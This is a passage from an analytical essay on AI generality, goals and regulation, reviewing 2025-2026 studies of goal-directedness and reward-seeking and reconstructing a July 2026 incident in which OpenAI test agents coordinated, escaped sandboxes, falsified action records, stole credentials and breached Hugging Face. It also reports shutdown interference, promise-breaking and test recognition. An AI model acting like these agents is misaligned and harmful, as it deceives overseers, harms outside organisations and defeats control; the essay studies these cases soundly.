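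Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The case fits the idea of strange intelligence, because a person who could do mathematics at the level of the best models would probably notice that the rent was due. But many human shopkeepers have done no better, and one shop is weak evidence.

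Lists of what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave those two leading models scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But progress was uneven. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash tested in October scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

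Part of the jump came from the software around the models. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and up to 99.9% in OpenAI's own set-up, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard one. People also rely on memory and notes, so using this software isn't cheating. But the higher score measures a model together with its software, so comparing it with another model's score in the standard set-up, as many news reports did, exaggerates the improvement.

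AI is now largely general, if that means doing well across a wide range of tasks, including some unfamiliar ones. The leading models can write, program, prove theorems and learn new games. It is harder to say whether they match people across most cognitive tasks, because the answer depends on the tasks, the required reliability and the software used. Pluralists can explain this uneven performance more easily than realists can. Realists can reply that the gaps are closing, and the ARC results give them some support.

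### Whether the choice of rules follows

Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists tend to support capability-based rules and international safety standards, while pluralists prefer rules that vary with use and setting. This description is plausible, though they base it on examples from the literature and did not survey anyone. Their example of the pluralist approach is the EU AI Act, which sorts many systems by how people use them. But the Act also has the capability-based rule on general-purpose models described earlier, so it fits both categories.

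The preferences don't follow from the theories. A capability-based rule needs a measure of the capability it covers, which can be as specific as breaking into computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that could create a pandemic pathogen or attack a power grid. A pluralist has a particularly good reason to test for these separately, since a model with very uneven abilities could be dangerous in one field while failing at ordinary office work.

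A realist could reasonably prefer use-based rules, because someone who believes that all minds belong on one scale can still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a system's power depends on what people let it do. Resolving the dispute over what intelligence is would not show whether it is easier to control a model before its release or a bank's use of it afterwards.

Pluralism does count against capability-based rules that set a threshold on a single score for general intelligence. If a law applied to any model above 60% on the Hendrycks scale, a small change in how the scale weights each ability could move a model across the line without any change in what it could do. A list of specific abilities avoids this problem, and the bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar moves toward such a list by naming "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence.

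Even a rule about one ability has to specify how to test it. If a regulator had set a limit of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have scored below it in the standard set-up and far above it in OpenAI's. For dangerous abilities, testers should use the best software that a determined user could plausibly attach to the model, because an attacker would have no reason to use anything worse.

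## Whether today's models have goals of their own

Tests of ability can show that a model could break into a computer network, but not whether it would try. That depends partly on its goals. People who disagree about whether AI has goals are often thinking of goals with different origins.

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books flights. Each customer gives it a goal that lasts until the agent books the flight. The developer has also trained the underlying model to be honest about prices, whatever the customer wants. This goal carries over from one customer to the next, but the developer chose it. Now suppose training also left the model with a tendency to make every booking look successful, even failed ones. If the model worked towards that result and adjusted when something got in the way, it would have a goal that nobody intended.

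An ordinary tool could have goals that a user or developer gave it, so only an unintended goal would support the claim that a model has goals of its own. The argument about escape also requires that the goal persist between tasks.

Developers can't be sure how well they have instilled a goal. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at good traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved a model's results on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

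### How fully models pursue a goal they are given

A system given a goal can fail because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it doesn't use the ability it has, so counting successes alone doesn't show how goal-directed the system is. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separated the two causes by measuring ability first.

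Their models stacked simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but every reading contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. From the errors in that test, the researchers simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. They then calculated:

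goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

For example, two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average. If a model measured well enough to reach 18 cm but its towers averaged 17.1 cm, it would have gained 2.1 cm of a possible 3 cm over random picking, for a score of 0.7. A score of 1 means that the model used all of its ability, even if it had little.

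The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on four such tasks, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually failed by measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but models still fell short.

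The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. But the researchers tested models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models because those models often made up the simulator's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, some of which can work for hours.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model with a low score could therefore be following a goal from its training rather than lacking goals.

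*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B by having it move one step at a time to a goal square on a map, and compared each step with the best one available. The model chose a best possible step 97% of the time on the smallest maps (7 squares wide) and 79% on the largest (15 squares wide). Rotating or reflecting a map made no significant difference, so the model seemed to be responding to the route rather than to a quirk of the layout.

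A key that the model did not need had more effect on it. When a map contained a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. Nobody gave the model the goal of collecting keys, but a weak tendency to move towards a familiar object is closer to a habit than to a goal. The model still reached its destination in 99% of those runs.

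Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behaviour-based measures of goal-directedness become problematic when a goal is vague or incompletely specified, when the situation is uncertain, or when several agents interact. For example, an observer who watched the CoinRun agent in training could have given it the highest score for pursuing the coin, even though it wasn't seeking the coin.

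### Looking for a goal inside a model

Researchers can try to get around this problem by examining a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the map from the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B. Their better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, but it was much worse at finding walls.

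The reconstructed maps helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the steps that were wrong on the real map, 58% were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been moving sensibly toward the goal but had its location slightly wrong. Some of those matches must be luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open map. Another probe used the model's activity just after it had finished reasoning to predict its next step, and was correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

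Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. To test whether the model used the information they had found, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a map where the goal or the model's own position was different. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, so they could not show that the particular activity they had read was guiding the model. The study covers one small model, and the goal the researchers looked for came from the prompt. An unintended goal would be harder to find, because researchers wouldn't know what to train the probe to detect.

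### What models prefer when the choice is theirs

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for goals in models' preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then checked whether the choices fitted a single scale of value. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for instance, should also prefer tea to water. The models' choices were surprisingly consistent, especially those of larger models. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would want, such as a model valuing itself above people.

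Critics reply that such preferences depend on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express can change when the format of a question changes slightly. Both findings could be right, since a model might answer consistently within each format but differently across formats. People's answers also vary with wording, but if rewording reversed a model's ranking, the original ranking would be poor evidence of what the model would pursue. Requiring a choice between two outcomes can also make indifference look like a preference.

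Even a stable ranking would not be enough to show that a model has goals, because the model gives nothing up when it chooses an answer about an imaginary outcome. A goal should affect what a model does when it has to act. *Utility Engineering* is good evidence that models' answers have more structure than random noise, and weaker evidence that the models have goals.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose goals and act on them. The player in their game is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions, then tries to find its recipe by combining ingredients in the right order. The player chooses potions freely for 144 rounds, then takes a surprise test on every recipe. The researchers ran the game 50 times with each of five models and compared the results with those of 175 people.

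People got the recipe right in 40% of the free rounds and 64% of the test questions. They typically explored, learned several recipes and then practised them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people in the free rounds but much worse on the test, because they had tended to repeat a potion they already knew how to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes and behaved the most like people, although its runs varied less than theirs. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like a human participant did little to close the gap overall.

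Some of the models' choices had little to do with the potions themselves. Three of the five models favoured whichever potion came first in the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly at alchemy but much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the same rules. Using made-up words instead did not improve its performance in the free rounds.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition of known potions as "reward hacking". That seems harsh, because nobody had warned the models about the test and making a potion successfully was a reasonable aim. The experiment shows that these models, most of them from 2025, did not choose goals as people do. This supports the claim that AI is different in kind more than the claim that it is goal-directed. The models were told to pick a potion, and nothing suggests that any of them still sought potions afterwards.

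### Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader

A model could acquire an unintended goal from the scoring process. It might learn to produce whatever its grader, usually another program, scores highly, instead of learning to do the task well. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in a racing game was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves as the developer wanted, so watching it would not reveal the reward-seeking.

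*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect reward-seeking. The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different authorities wanted. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the researchers can conclude that what the model has learned about the grader affects what it does.

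The method depends on the authorities having conflicting preferences. In early trials, a model that learned only what the grader liked might have concluded that users would like it too. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also put the information about these preferences into training rather than the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a strange statement in a prompt as a test.

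They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests, perhaps because its training had been the least successful.

The main experiment used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

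The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | After learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

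In each case, the documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version did what the grader would reward in both cases, so it was very honest when it had learned that honesty would score well. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce an aim that nobody intended. The copies differed mainly in the content of their documents about the grader and the leadership, so the comparison supports a conclusion about cause, which is rare in studies of models' goals. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two further models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests, and these models also followed the grader more than the originals did. In one test, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points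 for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

However, the o3 result comes from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. The extra training might have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check, and they left some authorities that might matter untested, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find the same effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the method needs adjusting.

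They also cite Anthropic's finding that another model, Claude Fable 5, internally distinguished situations where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. When researchers suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This intervention provides causal evidence, which the map-reading study could not.

### Why reward-seeking might spread during training

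Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts at a task, and those attempts average a score of 0.8, while the others average 0.6. If each round of training changes how often the model uses each approach in proportion to its average score, the odds of reasoning about the grader rise by a third each round. The share of attempts that do so would reach about 13% after one round and more than half after eight. If both approaches scored the same, the share would not change.

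*Physics of RL*, a blog post with its own simple model of reward-seeking, points out that biologists use similar equations to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. Real training doesn't follow such a neat rule, but the example shows how a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it directly, as long as it tends to occur in attempts that score well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

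A model trained on only one game can do well by learning a trick specific to that game. If it trains on a thousand different tasks, a trick that works in only one of them gets little practice, while working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. This prediction is awkward for developers, because varied training is also a natural way to make a model more general. But a theory of how traits spread can't show which traits a particular model has, or whether a trait amounts to a goal.

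Such models may not quite be pursuing reward, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible. For example, a model might aim to look good to evaluators whether or not this affects its score. Redwood's later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes the misalignment of current AI as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to a drive to do well in training and tests.

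In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that researchers need a better vocabulary and suggests describing a model as a collection of computational patterns that different situations activate. A pattern that favours the grader might then be strong when a model writes code and absent when it discusses a bereavement. If so, asking whether the whole model has a goal may be the wrong question. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings, and limit their conclusions to the settings they tested.

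### What would count as a persistent goal that nobody intended

Reward-seeking in o3 meets part of the description, since nobody wanted it and it appeared in several different tasks. But the experiments did not test whether the model would carry a plan from one task to the next, or give up a good score now to gain something later. A model that pursues only a high score on its current task can be dishonest and still have no reason to resist shutdown once the task is over.

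A model might also please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The method used by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish this from seeking reward for its own sake, because both would make the model follow the grader. The difference is important for control because a model with a further aim might stop cooperating once graders could no longer affect it.

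Stronger evidence might come from experiments in which researchers give an agent unrelated jobs, such as bookkeeping, travel booking and programming, and in all of them it tries to obtain extra computing power that the job doesn't need. It does so however they word the instructions, which never mention computing power. When they block one route, it finds another, so the behaviour is more than a habit. It continues after the agent has learned that graders will mark it down, which rules out ordinary reward-seeking. According to the developer's records, nobody set out to train the behaviour. Researchers also find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies it, and suppressing that pattern stops the behaviour in every job without making the agent worse at the work.

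None of these studies comes close to meeting all of those conditions. This lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring, because a model could have a persistent goal without meeting the conditions, especially if it behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

Some checks also require access that outsiders rarely have. Anyone can look for changes during Olmo's training, because its developer published the earlier versions. The o3 study was possible because OpenAI took part and supplied unreleased versions of the model.

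## What tests and incidents show about human control

A model could have a goal that nobody intended and still never escape control. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out two other conditions: the model would also need the capability to escape and an environment that gave it room to act. Researchers test capability by telling a model to do something hard and seeing whether it can. They study propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, by leaving the choice to the model. People can inspect the environment, which consists of permissions, networks and monitoring, without knowing how the model thinks.

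Removing any one of these three conditions would be enough if they were independent, but they can affect each other. A capable system may find a flaw in the controls that confine it and so change its own environment, and its propensity may vary with its surroundings. Both happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### What has changed since February 2026

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, drew on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but showed early signs of them. Systems were getting better at working alone, and they more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

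The judgment about long autonomous work became outdated fastest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Newer models then exceeded even the faster projection.

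By July, OpenAI was running agents for several days at a time. Agents can run for longer than they can work reliably, as GPT-6 Astra's 70 minutes at an 80% success rate shows. But agents that can pass notes to one another can keep a project going after any one of them stops, so a single agent's limits are no longer a good guide to what a group can do.

In August, OpenAI said that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which contradicts the February conclusion. Still, nobody has reported an AI system that people could not eventually stop.

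### Deception and resistance to shutdown in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of control have mostly examined how models tend to behave. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) found that models cheated on its tests while aware that users would not want them to. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Along with the blackmail attempt and the broken promises in the o3 study, these results leave little doubt that models sometimes deceive people and break rules without being told to.

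The evidence on shutdown is more open to dispute. In 2025 Palisade Research, another nonprofit, reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the result and found that the models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The models may therefore have resisted because they misjudged which instruction mattered more, rather than from any drive to survive. Palisade still found some resistance under clearer instructions.

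When a model disables its off switch because of a misunderstanding, the result still matters for human control, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better instructions could correct a misunderstanding. If the model has a real aversion to shutdown, however, they might only teach it when to hide that aversion.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1970s, several teams of psychologists tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan, which her trainers took for a name she had invented. She might have been pointing out some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, reviewed his videotapes and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' signs.

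In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argued that researchers studying AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, were too quick to attribute human traits to models and relied too much on striking anecdotes. They also found that the field had no strong theory of what scheming is, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it. They wanted the research to continue with more rigour, including proper control conditions. For example, someone who claims that a threat of shutdown caused a model to lie should check how often it lies without the threat.

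Safety researchers can reply that they are often asking whether safeguards can fail, and a single incident can show that. A chimpanzee outside its cage shows that the cage can fail, even though one anecdote can't show that a chimpanzee has language. Researchers can also define deception by its effects, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues do. Some studies already use proper experimental controls, including the o3 experiment and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's work on shutdown.

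The reply works well for claims about what models can do and less well for claims about what they want. A transcript in which a model writes that it must avoid shutdown may not show what the model wants, because it learned to write from people, who have been telling stories about machines like that for a century. The criticism of anecdotes was also stronger when most of the cases were short scenarios written by researchers, but the most important evidence now comes from an event that nobody staged.

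### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but all the agents could install software from a shared package store on OpenAI's network.

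OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in a shared store and found a way through it to the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant they were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

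On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Staff from METR and Redwood Research reconstructed what followed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

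The agents took four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a short summary of the investigation. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one without exploiting anything. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so hundreds of agents spent the next several days trying to get around something that wasn't there.

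The agents divided up the work. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, some tried to tamper with the scorer, and others looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. The agent that had first asked for help passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget and went on to send hundreds of assignments. Recruiters sought out agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the group useful information.

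The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login details exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used them to run commands on its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. They obtained some private data and the credentials for further systems. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

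Agents then went further into OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, eleven days after the request for help. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and made its role public on July 21.

OpenAI first called the episode an "unprecedented incident", Fortune (2026) reported. In August it called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and California sued the company in November. Hugging Face, a separate company, disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part. That makes it hard to believe this case is fear-mongering, which is how some critics dismiss such reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly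 slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026).

### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues had stronger evidence for their counts than for the agents' motives. They had about 1,300 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent behind each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

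The evidence for the agents' motives comes from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. It suggests that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer. The agents expected the scorer to check their actions but apparently not their reasoning, which they did not seem to be trying to disguise. This makes the reasoning better evidence than if they had written it for an audience.

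At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description.

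Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and nearly all the others on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may make the agents look more innocent, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. Summerfield's criticism applies here, because the public knows the incident largely through anecdotes selected by a sympathetic interpreter. In the Singapore Consensus, published the same month as the break-in, Bengio and colleagues had warned that people may struggle to verify oversight that developers hand over to AI.

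OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation and could remove confidential material from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had already published. The investigators could not run the main model. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to those two questions would best show whether the agents had goals of their own.

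### Goals of their own, or a bad test with weak containment

People who expect capable AI to acquire its own goals can find a lot of support in the break-in. Nobody told the agents to communicate, attack another company or take over a research cluster. When one route failed, they tried another. OpenAI found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro predicted similar behavior in 2007.

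Training also seems to have encouraged the behaviour. During a run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI saw rising rates of unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the test infrastructure. Training then reinforced some of this cheating. The tendency carried over into later evaluations, so one badly designed test does not fully explain it. It resembles the reward-seeking that grew stronger in o3.

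Those who see AI as a tool can argue that the agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, passing the test, by means it had failed to rule out. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were under pressure to succeed at tasks that were often impossible, and their training had not taught them to stop and report a broken task.

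Containment was weak as well. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products and was not monitoring the model's written reasoning during these evaluations. It later found that, in the same kind of test, the model attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

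These are good reasons to think that this break-in was avoidable, but they are less reassuring about the next one. Suppose that, without the usual safeguards, one agent in ten would attack infrastructure, and that the safeguards reduce this to one in a thousand. A company running 50,000 agents should still expect about 50 to try, and in July a single request for help was enough to start the message board. The estimate about monitoring also benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what to look for.

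Other organisations have had the same problem as OpenAI. AISI, which tests dangerous models, disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. If even specialists have trouble containing agents, regulators should plan for weak containment as a normal condition.

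Neither interpretation fully explains why agents helped one another. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would not give up its chance to help the others. Some volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. OpenAI also suspects that the cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked as teams.

Agents also adopted goals from one another. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then read another agent's "GO" on the message board and treated it as authorisation. No user or developer had given it this new goal, and training had not instilled that specific goal either. Someone who tests agents one at a time could easily miss this.

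A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical." Others rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, because they considered it manipulation. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so a single fixed goal does not easily explain why some attacked and others refused. Betley's suggestion that different situations activate different patterns in a model fits better. It still leaves a risk, because one situation can activate the same pattern in 700 copies.

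The break-in does not meet the standard proposed earlier for a persistent unintended goal, because most of what the agents did still served the aim of passing a test. It was also not a full loss of control, since Hugging Face and OpenAI regained control within two weeks. But for several days the agents had the capability, propensity and opportunity to act, and needed no grand ambition to do so. They created much of that opportunity themselves by finding a way out of sandboxes that had no internet access. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to let AI capability grow while restricting its power.

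### The UK's hardest hacking test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of a much harder test of the same skill. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. It was only in April that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

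This is evidence only of capability, since AISI told the models to break in. The environment was also easier than a real one in some respects, because no defenders were trying to stop the attack and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the researchers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the public versions perform.

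GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet in July Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits against Hugging Face and copied some of its private data into a public dataset. The agents were part of a large group that shared its discoveries, and Hugging Face's systems had flaws that nobody had yet found. A model that fails the hardest test on its own can therefore still take part in a real attack, and a regulator who used the test to separate safe models from dangerous ones would have wrongly classified Sol as safe.

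### Models that recognise a test

All the laboratory evidence about control has a further weakness because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call behaviour that undermines control a major practical challenge for safety testing. A model might hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

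A hypothetical example shows how much less useful a test becomes when models can recognise it. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes that tendency 80% of the time, while safe models always pass. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test three times in four and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 20% of them. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the original 10%.

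Awareness of testing could also make models look worse than they are. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may misbehave because the story seems to need a villain. But this doesn't excuse what the agents did in July. They knew they were in an evaluation, but many also noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real company outside the scope of their task.

More realistic tests would help, but agents are good at working out where they are running. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide who owned the sandbox. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

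The problem affects some results more than others. A model can fail a hacking test on purpose, but passing one requires the ability to hack, so the Zero Energy result stands whether or not the models knew that the network was simulated. Good behaviour is much easier to fake. A developer's report of a clean record in alignment tests is therefore weaker evidence than a report of a successful break-in, and it becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests.

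## Why expert disagreement defeats ordinary risk assessment

A regulator who can't rely on a clean test record can still ask experts how likely a disaster is, as regulators in other fields routinely do. Engineers who assess a dam, for example, can look up how often similar dams have failed. But experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from about zero to near certainty, so the same rule can look wasteful or urgent depending on whose estimate the regulator uses.

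### How far apart the estimates are

Some of the newest figures come from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's ninth survey wave, covers answers from May 19 to June 10, 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

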